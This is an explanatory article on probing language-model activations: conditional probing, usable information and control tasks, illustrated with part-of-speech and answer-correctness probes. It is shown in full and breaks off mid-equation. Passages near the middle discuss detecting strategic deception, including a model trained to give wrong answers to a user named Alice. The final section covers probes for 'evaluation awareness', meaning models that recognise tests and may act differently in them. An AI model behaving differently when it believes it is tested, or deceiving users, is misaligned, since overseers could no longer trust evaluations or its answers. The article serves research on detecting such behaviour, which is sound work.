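# Testing whether a model's internal features carry information beyond known proxies

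## What it means for an internal feature to add information

A neural network such as a large language model processes its input in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation or hidden state, for each piece of the input. Since about 2016, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, on these numbers to find out what they correspond to. A probe might predict whether a word is a noun, whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. Training the probe doesn't change the network.

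Probes can often predict a property from a model's activations, but this success is hard to interpret because something much simpler, such as the identity of a word or the length of a question, often predicts the same property. An internal feature (a pattern in the activations that tracks some property) adds information only if it improves on the prediction that the simpler predictor already gives.

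### A probe for correct answers

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried to predict, before a model had written any of its answer, whether the answer would be right. They tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. For each question, they recorded the activation at the last token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), then let the model answer and graded the answer. Correctness is the target, the property they hoped to find in the activations.

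Their probe is very simple. They averaged the model's activations over all the questions it got right to get $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and over all the questions it got wrong to get $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The difference $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$ is a direction in activation space. A new question with activation $h$ gets the score $(h-\mu)^\top w / \lVert w \rVert$, where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. The score measures how far $h$ lies from the midpoint in the direction of $\mu_{\text{true}}$.

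A probe can do well on its training questions by fitting chance patterns in them. So they split the data into five parts, fitted the direction on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test set once. Held-out testing is easy to get wrong when one item yields several rows. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a single-author preprint, attributes inflated results in Kirin's earlier paper partly to rows from the same source item appearing in both the training and test data.

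The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random question the model got right above a random question the model got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the trivia probe reached 0.804.

### Proxies and baselines

The probe may have detected something like the model's own confidence that it can answer, or it may have detected whether the question is about something famous. Fame would be a proxy, meaning a known, simpler quantity that correlates with the target and could explain the probe's success.

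A hypothetical example shows why we can't distinguish between the two from the score. Suppose half the questions concern famous things and half obscure ones, the model answers 80% of the famous half and 20% of the obscure half correctly, and a probe detects only fame. If we draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, there is a 64% chance that the right one comes from the famous half and the wrong one from the obscure half, so the probe ranks them correctly. There is a 32% chance that both come from the same half, so the probe ties, which counts as half a success. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, about the same as the real probe's. Yet among the famous questions alone, this probe does no better than chance.

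This worry applies to question difficulty. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used about 4,000 problems from a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, with difficulty ratings based on the students' results. From activations recorded before the model began to answer, their probes ranked the problems by human difficulty with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, and by the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Noise may explain some of the gap, since they estimated one model's success rate from five answers per problem, but with fifty answers per problem the correlation was still only 0.64. The proxy, human difficulty, was therefore easier to find in the activations than the target, the model's success rate. However, the probe predicted failure better than the human ratings did, so it was not relying on human difficulty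 alone. The same problem arises in linguistics, where *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may be accurate because it detects which word is present.

Researchers measure how well the proxies predict on their own by building a baseline, a predictor that uses the proxies but no activations. Lugoloobi and colleagues used question length and word counts. For one small mathematics model, the probe scored 0.84, compared with 0.61 for length and 0.64 for word counts. For a general model of the same size, length alone scored higher (0.73) than the linear probe (0.68).

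Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They had a separate OpenAI model turn each question into a vector, and trained a classifier on those vectors, without the activations, to predict which questions the model under study would get right. On TriviaQA, the classifier beat the probe for five of the six models (0.852 against 0.804 for Llama 3.1 8B). When they applied both predictors, without retraining, to questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, the order mostly reversed. For Llama 3.1 8B on cities, the probe scored 0.732 and the classifier 0.663. They interpret the reversal as proof that the activations carry a signal missing from the question's surface meaning. It is good evidence that the probe relies less on quirks of TriviaQA than the classifier does, but the comparison doesn't show whether a text classifier trained on more varied questions would have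 closed the gap.

Activations can score below a baseline and still add information to it. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a representation that records part of speech only for words that can be more than one part of speech. Such words are fairly rare, so a probe on this representation would score below a probe on word identity, but the representation would supply the information that word identity lacks. The relevant comparison is between the baseline alone and the baseline plus activations, and the improvement is the conditional gain. This gain can be tiny even when a probe on the activations alone scores well. In one experiment in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), activations alone scored 0.944, the baseline 0.989 and the two together 0.991.

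### Why the text already holds the information

In one strict sense activations can never add anything to the text. The argument comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, who proposed to measure what a representation $R$ holds about a target $T$ by Shannon's mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the target beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ the uncertainty that remains once one has seen $R$. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that for any function $f$ and any input $S$,

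$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S).$$

Computation can discard information but cannot create it. A fixed model's activations are a function of its input text, so they contain at most as much information about any target as the text does.

Pimentel and colleagues argued that if no two sentences produce the same activations in BERT, an early language model from Google, the activations hold exactly as much information as the sentence, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. They consider this assumption mild because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, though they set aside the limited precision of real computers. Even without the assumption, the activations add zero bits of information once the text is given.

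In the trivia probe experiment, for example, the experimenters switched off random sampling, so a given model always gave the same answer to a given question. The reference answers were also fixed, so the question determines whether the model will be right. The function from question to verdict consists of running the model and grading its answer. Mutual information accounts for every function of the question, including this one, however much computation it takes.

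Critics such as Hewitt and colleagues object that mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. A document and its encrypted copy have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but the encrypted copy is less useful because the cipher must first be broken. Both sides accept the theorem. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would teach us about language rather than about the representation, and urged the field to define "ease of extraction" precisely. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that mutual information was the wrong quantity to estimate, and turned to usable information, which counts only what a given family of predictors can extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) also accepts that BERT's representations hold the same information as the sentence, but proposes a measure under which processing can add information.

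Information "beyond the text" has to mean information beyond what a stated reader gets out of the text, so every such claim is relative to the reader. A reader here is a family of predictors, such as linear classifiers on word counts or a second language model. Kirin's probe used a small model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for a weak reader, the model's confidence in its tokens. A stronger reader, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens, did about as well as the probe.

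### Three kinds of target

What it takes to get beyond a proxy also depends on the target.

Part of speech is a property of the text. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, and the context shows that it is a noun in "love is blind". Anyone who knows English can supply the label from the sentence, so activations can at most make it easier to extract. If a simple probe on the activations predicts part of speech better than word identity alone does, the model has used the context and encoded the result in a form the probe can read.

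Whether an output is correct depends on the world as well as the output. If a country moves its capital, an answer that was right becomes wrong, although the text and the model's activations stay the same. A probe therefore can't detect correctness itself from the activations. It can detect something in the model that tends to accompany correct answers, such as familiarity with the subject, and the test is whether this identifies errors that expressed confidence and question difficulty miss. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found signs that such a signal can be specific to one dataset. The directions they fitted on their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which they attributed to cues peculiar to each dataset. The direction fitted on trivia questions scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on grade-school mathematics problems, close to guessing.

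A model's beliefs and goals are facts about the model that its text may not reveal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes mistakes and false statements made without that intent. In one of the paper's examples, a model has been trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice. The transcript would look the same whether the model planned to mislead Alice or had only learned a reflex. Smith et al. think the reflex is more likely, but testing this would require varying the circumstances.

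The data-processing bound is also weaker here than it looks, because it holds only for one fixed model. Two models with different weights could produce the same transcript, one honestly and the other dishonestly, and their activations could still differ because activations depend on the weights as well as the text. Internal evidence therefore has the most to offer for this kind of target, but it is also hardest to check here, because computing an AUROC requires labelled cases. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and that current models may not have determinate beliefs and intentions.

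### Ways of handling a proxy

Researchers can condition on a proxy by including it in the baseline and measuring what the activations add. They can cross the proxy with the target by building a dataset in which the two vary independently, for instance by choosing questions so that the model succeeds equally often on easy and hard ones. They can also match cases, comparing only those with the same value of the proxy. Kirin did this by pairing a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, a small sample. A stricter design keeps the text identical and varies only the model or its training, so that someone reading the text can only guess the target. Finally, researchers can erase the proxy by removing from the activations whatever lets a stated class of probes predict it, then look for the target in what is left. This is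 harder when a model stores the proxy and the target along overlapping directions.

### Decodable and used

Even a clear conditional gain shows only that a probe can decode the target, not that the model uses it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers may not use a property that a probe finds in earlier ones. Testing for use requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a well-known example from 2021, in which Elazar and colleagues removed the direction a probe had found and measured how the model's performance changed.

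Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made the test finer. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and split its activations into many small components with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary). Then they deleted components in groups:

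| Components deleted | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Weighted heavily by a truth probe and influential on the output | 13–27% |
| Weighted heavily by the probe only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The selection method explains some of this contrast, since the first group was chosen partly for its effect on the output. The top two figures were also closer on held-out data, at 12% and 8.5%. Still, only about one in eight of the components most important to the probe was also among the most important to the output.

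Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects for others changed the model's answer, although probes found little trace of the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

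A comparison across models gives less direct evidence for the same conclusion. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, measured how well probes recover sentence structure from 32 language models and found that this did not predict how reliably the models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The one significant correlation, for the agreement of words like "himself", is doubtful because a control probe trained on word meaning could also correlate highly with a test of grammar.

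It is still unclear whether the model uses its internal signal of correctness. Kirin steered the model along directions taken from probes, and the model's answers did not improve. This could equally mean that the model never uses the signal or that the steering was poorly done.

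## Part of speech beyond word identity

Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so word identity is an obvious proxy for it. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that has only learned to map "walk" to "verb". Such a probe will usually be right, but it would fail on "a long walk".

A probe can predict most part-of-speech tags from the words alone. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, first gives each token a vector that doesn't depend on the surrounding words, and its twelve layers then mix in the context. Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on RoBERTa to choose among 17 part-of-speech tags. The probe on the starting vectors was right 90.8% of the time, and the best probe on any single later layer was right 97.6% of the time. Given how accurate the first probe was, the second figure is not by itself strong evidence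 that RoBERTa represents the grammar of the sentence.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. They used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew a tag at random, with common tags more likely, and gave it to every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere. They called this a control task. A language model has no reason to encode these random tags, so a probe should be able to learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

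Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that runs two recurrent layers over a layer of word vectors. These are their results for the first recurrent layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
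| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are practically tied on the real tags. But the network with 1,000 units also learned arbitrary tags almost perfectly, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to ten units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and recovered much of the selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, left selectivity at 4.1. When the task was to find the word each word grammatically depends on, the large network scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0) than on the real one (92.3).

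The probes also made different mistakes. The large network often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in a company name, while the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detected signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately, then combined them. If so, the distinction came partly from the probe rather than entirely from ELMo.

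Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first and second recurrent layers differently. The linear probe was more accurate on the first (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang's explanation was that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses this information.

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) applied the control to Meta's Llama-3-8B, using a sparse autoencoder to convert the model's activations into about 130,000 features. They concluded that memorising words can't explain how well their probes recovered part of speech.

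*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to another proxy, the position of a hidden state in a model's chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed, and patching succeeds more often with states from early positions. One control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. This preserves each position's success rate, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only from position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than that of these control probes by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

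### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues objected that random tagging is too unlike language. Real tagging is interesting largely because some words, such as "love", can be either a noun or a verb. The control task gives each word a single fixed tag, so the best possible model is one that memorises each word's tag and ignores context.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) evaluates a probe that works through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation contributes nothing to learning random labels. That assumption is doubtful, because any labelling of words is easier to learn from a representation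 that makes the words easy to identify.

For our purposes there is a more basic difficulty. High selectivity doesn't show that the activations hold anything beyond word identity. Suppose a set of word vectors places nouns near other nouns and verbs near other verbs, each according to its usual tag. A linear probe would learn the real tags easily and the random ones with difficulty, so it would be selective, although the vectors contain no context at all. Hewitt and Liang's own figures lean this way. They passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network with random weights, and the linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6. (This isn't a pure case, since even random weights mix in some information from neighbouring words.)

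In his dissertation, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, Hewitt (2024) called the control "a bit of a kludge" and said that he and his co-authors had only worked out the right approach in the next paper, on conditional probing.

### Subtracting the baseline or conditioning on it

Write $R$ for the activations from some layer, $B$ for the baseline (here the word vectors at the bottom of the network) and $\text{Perf}$ for a probe's score on held-out data. The common practice, which Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing, is to train one probe on each and subtract:

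$$\text{Perf}(R) - \text{Perf}(B).$$

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

$$\text{Perf}([B; R]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]).$$

The square brackets join two lists of numbers end to end. The zeros replace the missing activations so both probes take inputs of the same length. Any other constant would work, as would a probe trained on $B$ alone.

The earlier example of a representation that records part of speech only for ambiguous words shows how much the two results can differ. Suppose the only tags are noun and verb, and they are equally common. In a text of 100 tokens, the word alone determines the tag of 90. The other 10 are words like "walk", half of them used as nouns and half as verbs. The representation encodes the tags of these 10 tokens and nothing about the other 90.

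A probe on word identity gets the 90 right and half of the other 10 right by guessing, so it scores 95%. A probe on the representation gets the 10 right and half of the 90 right by guessing, so it scores 55%. We can also measure the uncertainty in bits, where a token with two equally likely tags has one bit and a token whose tag is already determined has none.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Average uncertainty left |
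|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1.0 bits |
| Word identity | 95% | 0.1 bits |
| Representation | 55% | 0.9 bits |
| Both | 100% | 0 bits |

Subtracting the word-identity score from the representation's score gives 55% − 95% = −40 points. In bits, the representation removes 0.1 and word identity removes 0.9, so the result is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Conditioning on word identity gives 100% − 95% = +5 points, or 0.1 − 0 = +0.1 bits. Only conditioning shows that the representation supplies all the information that word identity does not provide.

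The two methods agree when the representation still contains all the information in the baseline, because adding the baseline then changes nothing. They give different results when the representation has lost some of that information. This can easily happen in a deep network, because late layers don't have to preserve the identity of the input word.

### Usable information

Reporting conditional probing results in bits requires a definition of uncertainty. Shannon's mutual information is unsuitable because it ignores how hard the information is to extract, even when conditioned on the word. Given the word, every layer that still distinguishes all sentences has the same mutual information with the tag, so the measure can't show whether the tag becomes easier or harder to extract from one layer to the next.

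*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) supplies the replacement. One first chooses a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, for example all linear classifiers. The $\mathcal{V}$-entropy of a target $T$ given a representation $R$ is then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big].$$

Here $f[R](T)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ gives to the correct label when given $R$. Its negative logarithm is the penalty, which is zero when the probability is 1, one bit when it is 1/2, and larger when it is lower. The infimum is the lowest average penalty that predictors in the family can reach or approach. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the same quantity for predictors given only a constant.

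Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the drop in this uncertainty,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

Hewitt and colleagues extended the theory to several inputs, which let them define conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R).$$

Conditional probing estimates this quantity when the score is the negative of the average penalty. The quantity can't be negative if the family includes predictors that ignore an input. A linear classifier can ignore an input by setting the weights on that input to zero.

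If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all functions, $\mathcal{V}$-information becomes mutual information. Under certain restrictions on $\mathcal{V}$, it becomes $R^2$, the share of variance that a regression explains. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that $\mathcal{V}$-information is directional, so what a predictor can learn about $T$ from $R$ needn't equal what it can learn about $R$ from $T$.

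Computation can create usable information. A layer of a network can make a word's part-of-speech tag available to a linear probe that couldn't have found it in the raw text. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, which limits only mutual information.

### Part of speech across the layers of ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to five properties: coarse part of speech (17 tags), finer-grained English part of speech, the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, named entities such as people and places, and the sentiment of a sentence. Their probes were affine functions (a linear map plus a constant) followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The baseline was each model's word vector layer.

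For ELMo's two recurrent layers they found, in bits:

| Property | Layer 1, subtracting | Layer 2, subtracting | Layer 1, conditioning | Layer 2, conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

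Conditioning on the word vectors shrinks the first layer's lead on coarse tags from 0.04 bits to 0.02. This partly supports Hewitt and Liang's conjecture. About half of the lead came from easier access to word identity, but the first layer still offers slightly more of the information that the word vectors lack.

These differences are small, and the table shows that the estimates are imprecise. In theory, conditioning can never give a lower value than subtraction, because a probe that also sees the baseline can ignore it. Yet for sentiment in layer 1, conditioning gives 0.17 and subtraction gives 0.18. The sentiment row uses a different dataset from the other rows, so the errors there may differ in size, but a difference of a hundredth of a bit is too small to support much of a conclusion.

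RoBERTa gives clearer evidence because it has more layers. The gains below for coarse part of speech follow from the uncertainties that Hewitt and colleagues report:

| RoBERTa layer | Subtracting | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.219 bits | 0.226 bits |
| 8 | 0.207 bits | 0.227 bits |
| 12 | 0.175 bits | 0.219 bits |

The advantage over word vectors shrinks by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtraction, but by only about 3% when measured by conditioning. The late layers keep nearly all of the grammatical information that the word vectors lack, and the information that fades was already in the word vectors. Someone who saw only the subtracted scores would conclude that RoBERTa computes part of speech early and then discards it.

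The finer tags behave the same way. For grammatical relations, conditioning narrows the differences between layers without removing them. For named entities and sentiment, it leaves the pattern unchanged. Sentiment is much easier to read from layer 7 than from layer 12 by either method. The gain falls from 0.181 to 0.060 bits by subtraction and from 0.188 to 0.076 bits by conditioning. Whether the correction matters therefore depends on the property, and one can't tell without running it.

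### What the gain depends on

A conditional gain depends on the family of probes. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately take no position on the right family, and treat the choice as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. A linear probe may miss part of that property. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on grammatical dependencies, the most accurate probe was a neural network (92.8%, against 91.0% for the simpler bilinear probe), even after they tuned both for selectivity. But a richer family doesn't necessarily produce a larger gain, since it may also extract more from the baseline.

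The probe family also affects what counts as "beyond word identity". RoBERTa's word vectors have 768 numbers each, and a linear probe with 17 outputs has far too few weights to store a separate tag for every word. It may miss the usual tag of some words, even though the word alone determines it. If a later layer makes the usual tag easier to read, the conditional gain rises even if the layer adds no information from context. This seems a real possibility, since in the control task the linear probe on ELMo recovered only 71.2% of the random tags, which depend only on the word. A stricter baseline would add a table of how often each word carries each tag in the training data. Hewitt and colleagues used only the word vectors, so some of their 0.22 bits may be information about word identity that the later layer made easier to read.

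One can also choose a different baseline, which changes what the gain measures. The baseline may be a single proxy or, as in later work on correct answers, a set of signals.

The size of the gain depends on the data. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the noisy results of several studies into one estimate, as a medical meta-analysis does. Each study's proper weight depends on its sampling error, which the network receives as input, and on how much the true effects differ between studies, which the network must infer from the results. Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight, using the sampling errors as the baseline, then switched to data in which sampling error mattered more than differences in true effects.

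After the switch, the conditional gain in $R^2$ fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the headroom, the most that the full input could have added to the baseline, fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain divided by the headroom is about 0.95 both before and after. The network therefore recovered about the same share of the available information, so the smaller gain is not evidence that its representation deteriorated.

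The same can happen with part of speech, where a text with few ambiguous words will give a small conditional gain however well the model handles context. In the RoBERTa experiment, the word vectors leave 0.335 bits of uncertainty about the coarse tag, and adding layer 4 removes 0.226 bits. If the full sentence determines every tag, the headroom is the full 0.335 bits and layer 4 provides about two-thirds of it. Garg could calculate the headroom exactly in the artificial task because he had generated the data. For real text, researchers have to estimate it, and if they underestimate it, the model's share will look too large.

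### Predicting activations from features

All these methods predict a property from activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead use an "encoding probe", which predicts the activations from a set of known properties. Neuroscientists have long done the same with recordings of brain activity.

In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. We can't infer from these accuracies which property shapes the activations more, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in their number of possible answers. Reversing the probe, so that a regression reconstructs the activations from both properties, allows their contributions to be compared in the same unit.

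Shen and colleagues used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. For text they took about 180,000 tokens from transcripts of audiobooks and gave the regression two blocks of features. The syntactic block held part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the sentence's syntax tree, position in the sentence and similar quantities. The lexical block held fastText vectors, which are 100 numbers per word that stay the same in every context. They measured the share of variance in the activations that the regression failed to explain,

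$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2,$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared errors on held-out data and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ the total variation. Then they removed one block, refitted the regression and recorded how much the unexplained share rose. If syntax were only a by-product of word identity, removing the syntactic block while keeping the lexical one should make no difference.

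Removing the part-of-speech block made a difference in BERT and in both tested versions of wav2vec2, but removing the lexical block always hurt more. Both effects were larger in BERT than in the speech models, and training wav2vec2 to transcribe speech increased both.

Experiments on the speech models showed that a probe can decode a property even when that property accounts for very little of the activations. Shen and colleagues trained one version of wav2vec2 to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still use the model's top layers to distinguish speech sounds with fair accuracy. But removing the phonetic features barely affected the reconstruction of those layers, while removing speaker identity left almost all of the variance unexplained.

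The finding that words contribute more than syntax is less secure, because a block with more numbers can explain more variance whatever it contains. Shen and colleagues tested this on wav2vec2 by compressing the lexical block. With 25 numbers per word instead of 100, the block kept about 57% of its contribution, and with 10 it kept about 29%. They therefore put more trust in comparisons of the same block across different models. They also checked that the effects of removing a block didn't come merely from giving the regression fewer inputs. In the speaker experiments, shuffling a block's values among the samples had almost the same effect.

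Their evidence that BERT encodes syntax beyond the words has two weaknesses. The syntactic block includes a word's position in the sentence, and BERT adds a code for position to every token before its first layer, so some of the block's contribution may not come from grammar. The fastText vectors are also a poor proxy for word identity. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from them with only 62.8% accuracy, compared with 90.8% from RoBERTa's word vectors (on different text). Removing the syntactic block from the regression may therefore remove information about many words' usual part of speech, as well as whatever the context adds. Moving position out of the syntactic block and adding each word's part-of-speech tag frequencies to the lexical block would show how much of the contribution remains.

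## Awareness of being tested beyond prompt format

Developers test AI models before releasing them, but the results are a poor guide to how a model will behave after release if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A model may recognise a test without saying so, so some researchers look for evaluation awareness in the model's activations, usually with probes and sometimes by having a model describe the activations in words.

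Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) reported finding it in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in their paper *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They built their main probe from pairs of short texts that ask the model whether it is aware of being evaluated. The texts in each pair are identical except that one ends with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". As with the trivia probe, the direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text. A new prompt's score is its projection onto that direction, averaged over its tokens.

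On a dataset of prompts labelled as test or ordinary use, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and random directions 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than spurious correlations.

Their evidence is weaker than that, partly because they picked the best of the model's 80 layers using the same dataset that gave the 0.816, which inflates the figure somewhat. The baselines are also very simple. Test prompts often have lettered options, a single right answer and no small talk, and a character count captures little of this. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests were often more structured, and that it misclassified some real users' requests that resembled benchmark maths problems, such as a request to find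 the three least common values in a list.

### Crossing format with context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a crossed design to separate a prompt's context (test or ordinary use) from its format (laid out like a benchmark question or free-form). It has four cells:

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
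| Free-form | Opening turns from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT |

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages only 113, so a probe could have separated them by length. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts of each type. Devbunova matched only those two cells, and the rewritten requests are slightly longer and the MuTual turns shorter.

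Devbunova used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems, with instructions to preserve the task and not to mention evaluation. Each request was first matched to a benchmark it could plausibly fit, and those that fitted none were dropped. Some rewrites included an answer, which Devbunova removed. After that, a probe with the usual training classified 94–95% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, up from 55–70% when the answers were still included.

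Devbunova trained two kinds of probe on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe saw only benchmark questions and free-form ShareGPT messages, the usual contrast. The paired probe saw all four cells. At layer 24, they classified these percentages of prompts as evaluation:

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual turns | ShareGPT messages | ShareGPT in benchmark format |
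|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's classifications follow format in every cell. The 94.5% result is especially informative because the rewritten requests come from the same ShareGPT messages that the probe was trained on with the label "ordinary use", so changing the layout was enough to reverse the classification. When DeepSeek-V3 instead changed the tone, making the requests formal and academic but leaving them free-form, the probe classified almost none as evaluation. The results were nearly the same at the other layers Devbunova reports, from 8 to 31.

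Devbunova concludes that standard training can't isolate evaluation context, and that the paired probe learns evaluation context once format no longer predicts the label. The first conclusion is well supported for probes that contrast benchmarks with chats. It applies less directly to the main probe of Nguyen and colleagues, because its training pairs shared a format and the confound enters through the test data.

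### Which feature a probe adopts

In the standard training set, all test prompts are in benchmark format and all ordinary-use prompts are free-form text, so a probe can label them correctly using either the prompt's purpose or its format. Evaluating the probe on the two missing combinations, free-form tests and ordinary use in benchmark format, then shows which feature it uses.

In one experiment, researchers repeated this procedure for 37 features of text, including language, formality, hedging and lying. For example, they trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then gave it Spanish prose and English code. A fine-tuned model sorted these by language. The researchers did this for nearly every pair of features, then swapped the training and test texts, for a total of 1,326 tests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba.

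For each contest between features $A$ and $B$, they calculated how strongly the classifier sided with $A$ in the two left-out cells, as an average of log-odds $D_{AB}$. They found that they could give each feature a single strength $s$ such that

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B,$$

much as chess ratings predict the result of a game. When they fitted the strengths without a given pair, the strengths still predicted which of the two features a probe would adopt in 96.5% of cases. For probes, a feature's strength was roughly how far it shifts the average activation. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a model's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest features. Telling the model which feature to look for usually helped when the researchers fine-tuned it, but barely changed the probes.

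AI tools did most of the work under human direction, and the write-up gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. A simple model supports the result for probes, though. Suppose context and format each add a fixed vector to the activation, $c$ and $f$, so that

$$h = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_c\, c + x_f\, f),$$

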